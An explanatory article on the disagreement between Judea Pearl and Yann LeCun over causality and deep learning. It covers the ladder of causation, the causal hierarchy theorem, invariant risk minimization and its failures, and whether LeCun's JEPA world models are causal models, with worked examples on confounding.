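# Yann LeCun and Judea Pearl on causality and whether deep learning is "curve fitting"

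## What does Pearl mean by calling deep learning "curve fitting"?

Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun, both Turing Award-winning computer scientists, disagree about deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2018 Pearl said that the achievements of deep learning amount to "just curve fitting". He meant that the networks find patterns in data without any model of what causes what. LeCun, a founder of deep learning, replied that Pearl is partly right and partly wrong, and has since argued that AI needs learned "world models" that predict the effects of actions.

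Pearl, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. These let a program work out how probable a disease such as malaria is, given a patient's symptoms. He won the 2011 Turing Award largely for that work, according to *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a May 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine. He made the remark about curve fitting in that interview. By then he had studied cause and effect for about 25 years, and his new book described him as an apostate in the AI community.

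LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. NYU Tandon's *Professor Yann LeCun wins A.M. Turing Award, computing's highest honor* credits him with advances in deep learning and in convolutional neural networks, a foundation of modern computer vision. Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that he was chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded AMI Labs, which is developing world models.

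### What a network learns from data

Suppose a student plots ten measurements on graph paper and draws the straight line that passes closest to them. The student has picked two numbers, a slope and a height, to make a formula match the data. Training a neural network is the same sort of thing, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a far more flexible curve.

An engineer supplies pairs (x, y), say a photograph and the label "cat". For each x the network outputs a probability q(y|x) for every possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of −log q(y|x), a penalty that is large whenever the network gave the correct label a small probability. Over a very large dataset that average approaches

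H(Y|X) + D

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and D measures how far the network's probabilities lie from the true ones (it is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence). No choice of parameters changes H(Y|X). D falls to zero only when q(y|x) equals P(y|x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. So training is a way of estimating P(Y|X). The same holds for the first stage of training a large language model, with the preceding text as X and the next word as Y.

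In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) objects that P(Y|X) can be used to answer only one type of question. He does not dispute how well networks estimate it.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl ranks questions by the kind of knowledge one needs to answer them. Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, call the ranking the ladder of causation (Dana Mackenzie is a mathematics writer). Pearl's January 2018 paper gives each rung its typical questions and a formula:

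- Association, or seeing. What does a symptom tell me about a disease? The formula is P(y|x).
- Intervention, or doing. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? The formula is P(y|do(x), z), the probability of y when someone sets X to x and afterwards observes z.
- Counterfactuals, or imagining. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The formula is P(y_x|x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′.

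Shpitser and Pearl sorted causal questions into the ladder's levels in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008), before the argument about deep learning began.

The formulas on the upper rungs get their exact meaning from a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define the model as consisting of background factors U that it leaves unexplained, variables V that it explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each equation has a direction, so Y ← f(X, U) means that X helps produce Y and can't be rearranged to make Y produce X.

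The do-operator changes those equations. To find P(y|do(x)), Pearl replaces the equation that normally produces X with X ← x, leaves the others unchanged, and computes the probability that Y equals y. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evaluating one requires an extra step at the start, which is to keep only the values of U that fit what actually happened. Pearl then replaces the equation for X and recomputes Y with those values.

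Seeing and doing often lead to different conclusions because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. Confounders can also hide a real effect. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) imagine a drugstore that lets a program called Charlie set its prices. The store's records show no correlation between the price of toothpaste and its sales, so Charlie raises the price, and sales drop. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did. Competitors' prices had therefore affected both the store's price and its sales, and the records contained no case of the store changing its price alone.

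Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented medical case in which observed survival rates make a drug that is harmful overall look beneficial. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and is fatal to everyone else, and doctors had prescribed it mostly to the resistant group.

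If an analyst has measured the confounder Z, and has grounds for thinking there is no other, observations can still yield the effect of acting:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

Ordinary conditioning would weight the same terms by P(z|x), the share of each type of patient among those who happened to get x. A neural network can estimate the terms on the right-hand side, and Pearl writes that deep learning excels at this step, but the choice of formula has to come from outside the network. Pearl adds that in this example the data can neither support nor refute the causal assumptions, because a diagram with arrows linking all three variables has no testable implications.

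### Two pairs of models

Small examples show how little we can determine from the lower rungs alone. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time, so (1,1) and (0,0) each make up 45% of the observations, and (1,0) and (0,1) each make up 5%. In model A, X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X with a 10% error rate. Model B swaps the roles of X and Y. Both models produce exactly these percentages.

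If we intervene to set X to 1, the two models give different results. In model A, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.9. In model B, the intervention removes the equation that made X copy Y, so Y remains a fair coin and the probability is 0.5. A well-trained network will output 0.9 for P(Y=1|X=1) in both cases, and training it on more pairs will not change that. Model B resembles an example Pearl gave Quanta, in which X is a barometer and Y is a storm. A falling needle is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

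If hidden common causes are allowed, the table only narrows P(Y=1|do(X=1)) to between 0.45 and 0.95. X is 1 without intervention in half of all cases, and Y is 1 in 90% of those, which contributes 0.45. For the other half, the table doesn't show what Y would be if X were set to 1, so those cases could add anything from 0 to 0.5. More passive observation of X and Y cannot narrow the range.

An experimenter who could set X could tell model A from model B. On the next rung up, even experiments can't always distinguish two models. Let U be a fair coin flip (0 or 1) that nobody sees, let X be 1 if a patient takes a pill, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. In model C, Y = U, and the pill does nothing. In model D, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The pill then cures patients with U = 0 and harms patients with U = 1. The cures and harms cancel out, so in both models half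 the patients recover with or without the pill, and every experiment on X gives the same results.

Suppose a patient took the pill and recovered, so X = 1 and Y = 1. Under model C, U must have been 1, so the patient would have recovered without the pill too. Under model D, U must have been 0, since 1 xor 0 is 1. Without the pill, Y would have been 0 xor 0, which is 0, so the patient would not have recovered. A larger trial would not help tell the models apart, because nobody can go back and withhold the pill from the same patient. Bareinboim and colleagues use a close variant of this example, about a patient who dies after treatment, and trace it to Pearl's earlier work.

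### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are the rule. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models without causal loops that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. For a given true model, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model over the same variables that matches the true model on the lower rung also matches it on the higher. They proved that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being in that set.

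The result is even stronger for the step from seeing (rung one) to doing (rung two), because it has no exceptions. Whatever the true model, some other model has the same observational probabilities but different effects of intervention. The exceptions all concern the top rung. For instance, if Y copies X without error, experiments reveal the whole mechanism, and the counterfactuals follow from it.

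Matching on rung one means matching the entire probability distribution, so the theorem holds even if the learner has unlimited data. But it doesn't cover what the learner could infer by adding assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding which modest assumptions make a causal question answerable from observations. A causal diagram, which records what directly affects what, is often enough. A failure to collapse means that the lower rung leaves at least some causal questions open, not necessarily all of them.

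The theorem also does not limit what a neural network can represent. In *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), Xia, Lee and colleagues, including Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, built structural causal models whose functions are neural networks. They proved that every finite, loop-free structural causal model has a neural counterpart that matches it on all three rungs. Training on observations does not guarantee finding that counterpart, because other parameter settings fit the observations equally well but imply different effects. When the researchers added the causal diagram to the network as a constraint, they could use training to decide whether the data determined an effect and, if so, to estimate it.

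This also answers an objection that Pearl reports from machine-learning researchers. They said that curve fitting tries to maximise fit, whereas deep learning tries to avoid overfitting, which happens when a curve matches the accidents in its data so closely that it fails on new cases. Pearl replied that the objective does not matter, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", without reference to anything outside the data, stays on the first rung. The barometer example shows why he is right. A network that has completely avoided overfitting will predict storms from new barometer readings as well as anyone could, but its 0.9 will still be the wrong answer for someone about to push the needle. Pearl's reply applies only when the data come from passive observation.

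### What Pearl told Quanta, and what the phrase contains

Quanta describes Pearl as "underwhelmed" by the state of AI in its introduction to the interview. But when the interviewer suggested that he was not very impressed with machine learning, Pearl said that he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He was asking what should come next, and gave the example of a robot scientist that would plan an experiment and find new answers to open scientific questions. He also wanted machines that could talk with people about cause and effect, and say things like "I should have done better."

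In the same interview he said that associations are not enough for reasoning about interventions, and called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion". That is true of one part of what he meant by "curve fitting", because passive observations do not determine the effects of actions without further assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), who are outside Pearl's own school, accept this point in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of three frameworks, where they write that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. The wording is disputed. *Position* (2025) argues that probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference, and that statements to the contrary have left many people confused about its role. The two views are compatible, because an analyst can write one probability model that covers the world both as observed and after an intervention,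 but has to assume the link between the two, which the observations do not supply.

The phrase is less defensible as a description of the AI systems of 2018. Pearl told Quanta that deep learning was "all stuck" at the level of associations. In their newspaper essay of the same month, Pearl and Mackenzie conceded that machine-learning systems could reach the higher rungs where the rules are fixed, as in chess. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the rewards that follow, on the second rung. Even *The Book of Why*, in a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, limits its claim that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions to systems that "use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. That qualification makes the claim consistent with the theorem. Pearl's unqualified description fits an image classifier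 much better than a program that learns a game by playing it.

The phrase also implies advice about research. A 2019 TechTalks review of *The Book of Why* quotes Pearl's complaint that many AI researchers would like to "skip the hard step of constructing or acquiring a causal model". In his January paper, he concludes that human-level AI cannot come from model-blind learning alone and needs both data and models. He told Quanta that humans would program conceptual models of reality in perhaps ten years, and that machines would later propose such models themselves and test them against evidence. In the January paper, he counts causal discovery, which is working out which variables cause which from observations, experiments or both, among his field's achievements.

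The theorem only partly supports this advice. It shows that a learner needs something besides passive data, but leaves open whether that should be a diagram drawn by an expert, assumptions built into a network's design, or the results of the learner's own actions. Someone can accept all of Pearl's mathematics and still expect a neural network that acts in the world to learn much of what it needs about causes without being given a diagram.

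## What has LeCun said in reply, and how did Pearl answer?

LeCun and Pearl have argued mostly through other people. In *Controversy*, a thread on the forum of the fast.ai deep-learning course, a participant quoted Pearl's remark about curve fitting and said LeCun had responded to Pearl in a Bloomberg interview. Another interpreted LeCun as saying the matter was not very controversial.

In November 2018, Wired's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* reported LeCun's views on deep learning's critics in general. He agreed that deep learning needs too much training data, cannot reason and lacks common sense, and said he had been making these points for four years. But he still expected deep learning, properly designed, to provide the answer. He thought people learn to reason entirely by interacting with the world, without built-in rules.

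### LeCun's conversation with Lex Fridman

LeCun's fullest documented reply dates from July 2019, when the podcast host Lex Fridman put Pearl's view to him. Fridman had interviewed Pearl for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Judea Pearl* on Father's Day, 16 June, so nothing Pearl said in it is a response to LeCun's July remarks. LeCun was answering Fridman's one-sentence summary that Pearl worried current neural networks could not learn what causes what.

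"I think he's right and wrong about this," LeCun said. He accepted the criticism of classic neural networks, saying their designers "didn't worry too much about this". But he said many people were now working on causal inference, and mentioned a paper from the previous week on getting a neural network to pay attention to real causal relationships.

LeCun was right about the trend. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) wrote that Pearl's approach had long had little connection to machine learning, but that the field's interest in causality had grown significantly in recent years. That growth answers the worry as Fridman phrased it. Pearl's mathematical claim is narrower. He claims only that passive observations don't determine the effects of actions. More researchers can't change that, so LeCun's reply depends on what extra information they give the network. The paper he mentioned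 is the best test of his reply.

LeCun then said that people are not very good at judging causes either. He recalled reading, probably in a book by the AI pioneer Seymour Papert, that many young children say moving tree branches cause the wind. He added that for millennia people had attributed whatever they did not understand to a god.

This mostly misses Pearl's argument. A child who thinks moving branches cause wind has a causal model, but with the arrow pointing the wrong way. The model predicts that shaking a branch on a still day will create wind, which the child can test. A network trained on films of trees has only the association between wind and moving branches. Pearl wants machines that can hold a causal belief and reason from it, which a machine could do even if the belief were wrong.

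The remark is a stronger objection to Pearl's reliance on experts, because an expert who gets a cause backwards will draw a bad diagram. Pearl had described a partial safeguard to Fridman. Analysts who are unsure whether one variable affects another should draw the arrow anyway, since an arrow means only that an effect is possible. But each extra arrow makes it less likely that observations alone can answer the question, and if everything might affect everything else, the analyst has to run experiments. The safeguard also depends on analysts recognizing their uncertainty, so it doesn't help when one confidently leaves out an arrow that belongs there.

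Fridman suggested that people should encode causal knowledge into machines, which seemed unlikely to learn it on their own. LeCun began his answer with "whenever we can do intervention", then started talking about gods. The remark is a fragment, but he seems to have meant that people identify causes correctly when they can act and see what happens, and Pearl would agree with that.

LeCun also said that physicists don't believe in causality, because the basic laws of microphysics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. He acknowledged that large systems with unpredictable randomness clearly have a direction in time, and called the origin of that direction a mystery. Pearl had drawn the opposite conclusion from a related observation. He told Fridman that the equals sign in a physics equation goes both ways, so the equation cannot express that X causes Y but Y does not cause X. Yet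 any high-school student can use Hooke's law to say how long a spring would have been with a heavier weight on it. The student supplies the causal direction, and Pearl wanted a notation that would let a machine do the same. Drugs, prices and barometers are all large systems in LeCun's sense, so his point about microphysics doesn't affect Pearl's argument.

### Who supplies the diagram?

LeCun made his best objection before Fridman mentioned Pearl. He was describing expert systems, such as the 1970s medical program MYCIN, which reason from rules written by specialists. He said researchers had attached probabilities to the rules, and that this branch of AI had led to graphical models and causal inference. "The main issue with this is knowledge acquisition," he said, meaning the problem of turning a mass of data into a graph. He called it "essentially impractical" to rely on experts to write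 the knowledge down. He also considered symbols and logic incompatible with learning, and favoured replacing them with vectors and continuous functions, which a network can adjust during training.

Pearl had already conceded much of this. When Fridman asked whether his method still needed a human expert to propose the causes, Pearl said yes, at least for the initial model. An epidemiologist or economist with four or five major variables can write them down. But when Fridman asked about a robot picking up objects, Pearl said he did not know how to organise such a complicated world. He had been "spoiled by easy problems such as cancer and death", which involve perhaps 20 variables. For millions of variables, he suggested combining simple models from many fields through metaphor, but admitted that nobody had turned this into an algorithm.

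The difficulty begins before anyone draws an arrow, because most work on causality assumes that the causal variables are given, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. An epidemiologist's table has columns for smoking and cancer, but a robot's camera delivers millions of pixels, none of which is a cause in any useful sense. LeCun's objection is therefore a serious one to using Pearl's method to build a robot, but it doesn't show that a network can do without the knowledge that the expert used to supply.

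Pearl defended the order in which he works with a slogan, "representation first, discovery second". He argued that we can't work out how a machine should answer causal questions without a correct model until we know how it should answer them with one. He gave Fridman the example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain passes on the order, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Suppose a machine has data from 200 trials. In some there is an order, two shots and a death, and in the rest none of these happen. People who know how a firing squad works can say that the prisoner would still have died if rifleman A had refused to shoot, because the other bullet would have killed him. The machine can't work this out from its data, which include no trial where only one man fires. Pearl said that the facts do not reveal "the strings behind the facts".

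Fridman asked whether the machine could learn by "playful manipulation", Pearl's phrase for how babies learn about the toys in their cribs. Pearl said it could, and added that the manipulation might happen by chance, for instance if a rifleman was sick one day. If the prisoner died anyway, the machine would learn that one bullet is enough, provided that the illness was unrelated to anything else that might have killed him. Pearl thought such learning "doable to a certain extent". So even before LeCun replied, Pearl had accepted that a machine could learn causes from data in which something had disturbed the usual pattern.

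### The paper LeCun cited

LeCun was referring to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which Léon Bottou and David Lopez-Paz, the two researchers he named, wrote with Martin Arjovsky and Ishaan Gulrajani. The paper relies on the same sort of disturbance as Pearl's example of the sick rifleman.

Its best-known experiment uses pictures of handwritten digits. The network has to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers coloured the digits red or green so that colour was a better clue than shape in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the set-up, gives the numbers. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a network that uses shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test set.

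MIT Technology Review reported results from Bottou's May 2019 talk. An ordinary network scored 84.3% on digits with the familiar colour pattern and 10% when the colours were reversed. A network that used only colour would average 85% on the two training sets and score 10% on the test set, so the ordinary network had apparently learned little besides colour.

Bottou blamed the usual practice of mixing all the data together. If the two training sets stay separate, a learner can see that the reliability of colour changes from one to the other while the reliability of shape does not. The method looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, meaning every separately collected set of data. Let Φ be the part of the network that extracts features from an image, w the final step that turns features into a prediction, and R_e the average error in environment e. The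 method minimises

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible final step for Φ in every environment

Colour does not meet this condition. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single w is best in both. Shape does meet it, because a network that relies on shape should be 75% confident in every environment.

That condition is too hard to impose exactly on a large network, so the researchers also proposed a practical version. It fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the error in each environment:

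λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖², evaluated at w = 1

The penalty is zero if making all the network's outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Trained this way, Bottou's network scored about 70% with either colour pattern, not far below the 75% limit.

This is a real answer to Pearl's complaint that deep learning was stuck on associations, because the method uses information that a single pool of observations lacks. In Pearl's terms, the two training sets differ as if someone had changed the equation that produces colour and left the equation for the label alone. But the researchers had to decide which data to keep apart, and the method still produces a predictor. That predictor should stay accurate when the environment changes, but it doesn't include a causal diagram and can't answer a question like the one about rifleman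 A.

### When the method fails

Later work found that the method often fails even at prediction. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyzes mathematically when the method recovers the best invariant predictor. For linear models, it gives exact conditions, and the method fails more often than it succeeds. Under mild conditions, a predictor that uses only the unreliable features can satisfy the constraint with a lower training error than the predictor the researchers want, so training will select it. For non-linear models, the paper describes a classifier that comes extremely close to the optimum but does worse than chance on data sufficiently unlike the training sets.

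Part of the trouble comes from replacing the exact condition with a penalty. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows that the practical version finds the invariant predictor with the original settings. But the relaxed condition also admits predictors that the exact one would exclude, and with other settings these can have lower training error than the invariant one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, making colour the reliable clue rather than the digit. The practical version failed most clearly in that case, even though the problem looks like a mirror image of the original.

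*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes applying the original code to a different set of coloured digits. The researchers tried two ways of dividing the data into environments. In one, each label's two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. The method never did better than ordinary training, while a network given the digits in grey classified them well.

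*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares invariant risk minimization with ordinary training on three versions of the coloured digits. In the first version the label influences the colour, in the second a hidden factor influences both, and in the third the probability of each label given the image is the same in every environment. The new method has an advantage in the first two, where ordinary training stays biased however much data it gets. In the third, neither method is clearly better. So a researcher choosing between them needs some idea of how the data arose, the kind of knowledge Pearl says must come from outside the data.

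LeCun had said only that the paper addressed the problem, and it did. The later results show that the problem was still open, so they count against his reply if it is taken to mean that machine learning had already met Pearl's criticism.

### Pearl's essay on radical empiricism

Pearl set out his case against learning from data alone in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, which he posted on his blog in July 2020. The essay does not mention LeCun. Pearl was responding to an unnamed lecturer who had said that all knowledge comes from observed data, some of it through the senses and some of it passed on by culture or genes. Pearl calls this view radical empiricism, after the philosophical tradition that traces all knowledge to experience. He grants that it may describe evolution correctly, but gives three reasons why it is a bad strategy for machine learning.

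The first is expediency. Evolution is slow, and people often have to act on sparse data. Pearl's example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had to interpret unreliable figures quickly using existing models of how epidemics spread. LeCun's objection to expert-drawn graphs was also practical, and the two arguments suit different problems. Epidemiologists already had a theory of contagion in 2020, so making a machine rediscover it would have been foolish, but nobody has written down a comparable theory of everything a household robot might touch.

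Pearl's second reason, transparency, concerns how a machine represents what it has learned. Even knowledge that evolved from raw data must be represented somehow, and some representations can't support some inferences. Pearl's example is again conditional probabilities, which don't determine the effects of actions. This is his strongest reason because it applies however the machine acquired its knowledge.

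The third reason is explainability. People will use the machine's conclusions to set policy or assign blame, and people think in terms of cause and effect, so Pearl wants researchers to master that language. That is a good reason for a machine to give causal explanations, but it doesn't show that the machine must store its knowledge as a causal model.

Yoshua Bengio wrote to Pearl about the essay in August 2020, and Pearl published the correspondence beneath it. Bengio thought Pearl's approach made sense for a scientist who already knows a lot about how a system works. But he asked about a baby under three, a chimpanzee, or a robot that has to learn without theories from humans. He suggested that such learners might discover causes from observations that include the results of their own or other agents' interventions. He called these observations "still data, just of a richer kind".

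Pearl answered that causal modelling offers not only an expert's knowledge of a subject but also a general "template" with blanks for that knowledge to fill. He wrote that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli, including playful manipulation, come to understand the world differently because the baby is born with a richer template. Researchers should therefore, in his view, study the template, whether they get it from an expert or discover it from "invariant features of the data". He added that finding a needle in a haystack is close to impossible for someone who has never seen a needle.

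Bengio agreed, and said he would class the template as an inductive bias, the machine-learning term for whatever inclines a learner towards some patterns over others before it sees any data. In the version prepared for a journal, Pearl (2021) described what still divided them. Some researchers treat causal reasoning as a variety of machine learning, perhaps as a special inductive bias, whereas Pearl thinks that machine learning should supplement causal inference. This disagreement is much smaller than the phrase "curve fitting" suggests. Pearl's position was also closer to LeCun's than before, because he no longer asked for a human to draw every diagram, though he still wanted the learner to start with a template for one.

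### Did LeCun give Pearl a fair hearing?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, argued in an October 2022 ZDNet interview (*AI critic Gary Marcus*) that world models are about understanding causality, and that for LeCun to propose building them "and to neglect Pearl is shocking". Marcus also said, in what he called a paraphrase, that Pearl had complained that LeCun was nasty to Marcus but had not even bothered to mention Pearl.

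About a month earlier, Marcus (2022) had made his own complaint in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, listing seven points on which he believed LeCun was repeating him without credit. That essay also took up the case of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who had worked on world models in the 1990s, but did not mention Pearl. Marcus later repeated the charge in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, where he wrote that Pearl "was talking about causality for many years before LeCun was".

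Pearl's work on causality indisputably came first. When Fridman brought up Pearl in 2019, LeCun agreed with part of Pearl's criticism and pointed to work on the rest, so the charge that he refused to engage with Pearl is too strong. But LeCun spent only a few sentences on the criticism before turning to children and physics, and he did not discuss the do-operator or Pearl's reason for thinking that observations are not enough.

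LeCun has since answered Schmidhuber about where world models come from. In an April 2026 LinkedIn post, quoted in DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, he wrote, "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He credited engineers who worked on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, in the late 1950s and early 1960s. That may explain why he didn't think he owed Pearl a citation. An engineer steering a rocket needs a model that predicts what each thrust will do, and engineers were building such models decades before Pearl wrote about causes.

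## Is LeCun's world model a causal model in Pearl's sense?

The engineers whom LeCun credits wrote their models by hand, from the physics of the machine they wanted to control. In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed that machines should learn such models from data, largely by observing the world. He says in the paper that almost all of its ideas are older and that he is combining them.

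### How the system picks an action

The 2022 design works in a loop:

1. An encoder network turns the current observation x, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers s[0] that represents the state of the world.
2. A component called the actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), with each prediction serving as the input to the next.
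4. A cost function gives every predicted state a number, which is high for bad states such as a collision or a flat battery, and the system adds the numbers up.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total. Every component is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the cost. Where actions are discrete, as in a board game, it can use a search instead.
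6. The system carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and starts again.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In *World Models* (2026), his slides for an April talk at Brown University, LeCun describes AMI Labs' systems as using much the same loop, with a separate "guardrail" cost for unsafe predicted states.

### Why JEPA predicts representations

The world model in step 3 never predicts an image. LeCun explained why in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, published in the journal Daedalus. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of a video. Most differences between frames are also useless for planning. In 2022, LeCun gave the examples of a carpet's texture, leaves moving in the wind and ripples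 on a pond.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation s_x, another turns a later observation y into s_y, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second. Training lowers

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between the real and predicted representations, and z stands for whatever x does not reveal about y. Suppose x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations might keep the car's position, direction and speed and drop the trees along the verge, while z records whether the car went left or right.

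This objective has a useless solution. If the encoders output the same numbers for every image, the prediction is always perfect. LeCun calls this collapse. To prevent it, training also pushes each representation to carry as much information as possible about its input, and limits how much information z can carry, since otherwise z could contain the answer.

LeCun compares the result to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the positions of individual molecules. Pressure and temperature are the kind of variables a causal diagram needs. JEPA matters to the argument with Pearl because it is an attempt to get such variables from camera images without an expert to name them.

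### What LeCun says about causes

The 2022 paper contains little about causality, and it doesn't cite Pearl or use the do-operator. In the most relevant passage, LeCun lists five ways an agent can gather data, from passively watching a video to acting on the world. He writes that acting "enables the establishment of causal models" with which the agent can predict the consequences of what it does. He also thinks that an agent can infer the effects of actions by watching someone else act, and that it could in principle learn the laws of motion from observation alone. He says the main open question is how much an agent can learn without acting.

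By 2026 LeCun was using causal language freely. "You can think of it as a causal model: state, action, next state," he told Manyika. He described using a predictive model to search for the interventions that would give a chemical compound a desired property. He called this "the concept of a causal world model" and suggested using it to treat patients and control robots. The Brown slides define a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system.

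Pearl asked for something similar in 2018, when he told Quanta that nobody can expect a machine to behave intelligently in an environment it has no model of. Both men want a machine that can predict the result of an action before taking it. But by Pearl's standard, a causal model must correctly predict the effects of interventions, and a network with an input labelled "action" can still get them wrong.

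### When driving logs mislead a planner

Suppose a company trains a world model on records of 10,000 car trips. In 1,000 of them, the driver notices a hazard that the car's sensors miss, such as a cyclist outside the camera's view. Drivers brake in 90% of the trips with a hazard and in 10% of the others. When there is a hazard, 20% of the cars that brake crash, compared with 60% of those that don't, and no car crashes when there isn't one.

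| | Braked | Did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 900 trips, 180 crashes | 100 trips, 60 crashes |
| No hazard | 900 trips, 0 crashes | 8,100 trips, 0 crashes |
| Crash rate in the logs | 10% | 0.7% |
| Crash rate if every car did this | 2% | 6% |

In the logs, cars that braked crashed about 14 times as often as cars that didn't, because drivers brake when they are already in danger. A model that fits the logs perfectly will predict a crash rate of 10% with braking and 0.7% without, so a planner that uses it to avoid crashes will not brake. Training the model on more logs would not change this. But if all 10,000 cars had to brake, 2% would crash (20% of the 1,000 facing a hazard), compared with 6% if none of them braked.

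Suppose instead that the system drives in a realistic simulator and decides whether to brake by tossing a coin. Hazards are then equally common on trips with and without braking, so the crash rates are 2% with braking and 6% without, and the planner brakes. The network and its training objective are the same as before. The only change is that the hazard no longer influences the action.

In general,

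P(s′|s, a) = P(s′|s, do(a))

when the state s includes everything that influences both the choice of action and what happens next. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, an August paper from Imperial College London, give the conditions in full. Either someone randomises the actions, or no unmeasured factor affects both action and outcome once the state is known. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in each state, and setting an action must have the same effect as the same action has when it occurs in the data. If these conditions fail, they write, the left-hand side "is only a predictive conditional". *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies the idea to JEPAs and finds that, without hidden confounding, a network that minimises squared error learns the average outcome of each intervention.

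Tossing a coin is only one way to meet the conditions. If a better camera showed the cyclist, the model could learn the 20% and 60% rates from the original logs, since some drivers failed to brake even when there was a hazard. If an agent learns from its own driving and chooses actions using only s and some random variation, a hazard missing from s cannot affect its choice. It still has to try both actions in similar situations, including the one it expects to be worse.

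LeCun's claim that an agent can learn the effects of actions by watching others is therefore true only when the agent can see whatever guided the others' choices. Even if the camera records the cyclist, it may do so in only a few pixels, which JEPA's encoder may drop as unimportant detail. The cyclist is then a hidden confounder again, despite being in the raw data. JEPA's training encourages the encoder to keep information, which makes this less likely, but it doesn't specifically favor confounders.

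### Which questions each model can answer

An analyst using a hand-built causal model can set any variable and calculate what follows. In a JEPA world model, the variables are learned, the relations between them are spread over the network's weights, and the user can directly set only the action. For example, a driving model can predict what will happen if the car brakes, but it has no direct way of predicting what would happen if the traffic light ahead were green, unless changing the light is one of its actions.

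An engineer could try to edit the state, but there may be no single number in it that represents the light. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) measured this problem in PLDM, an existing JEPA-style model. In one simulated environment, they could reconstruct the true state from PLDM's representation almost perfectly (an R² of 0.989, where 1 is perfect). But when they matched individual coordinates with individual state variables, the average correlation was only 0.485, because the variables were mixed together across the coordinates.

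A world model trained on video alone stays on the first rung of Pearl's ladder, association. Video shows the order of events, but order doesn't establish causation, since a barometer's needle falls before a storm without causing it. Training on suitable actions takes the model to the second rung, intervention, for those actions.

Counterfactuals need more than that. Suppose a car in the randomised trips braked and crashed, and we want to know whether it would have crashed if it hadn't braked. The crash shows that there was a hazard, and among cars facing a hazard, 20% crash with braking and 60% without. These rates don't determine how many of the cars that crash after braking would also have crashed without it. Perhaps all of them would have, or perhaps none would have, because they were hit from behind when they braked. The probability that this car would have crashed without braking could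 therefore be anything from 0 to 1. For a car that crashed without braking, the probability that braking would have prevented the crash is between two thirds and 1.

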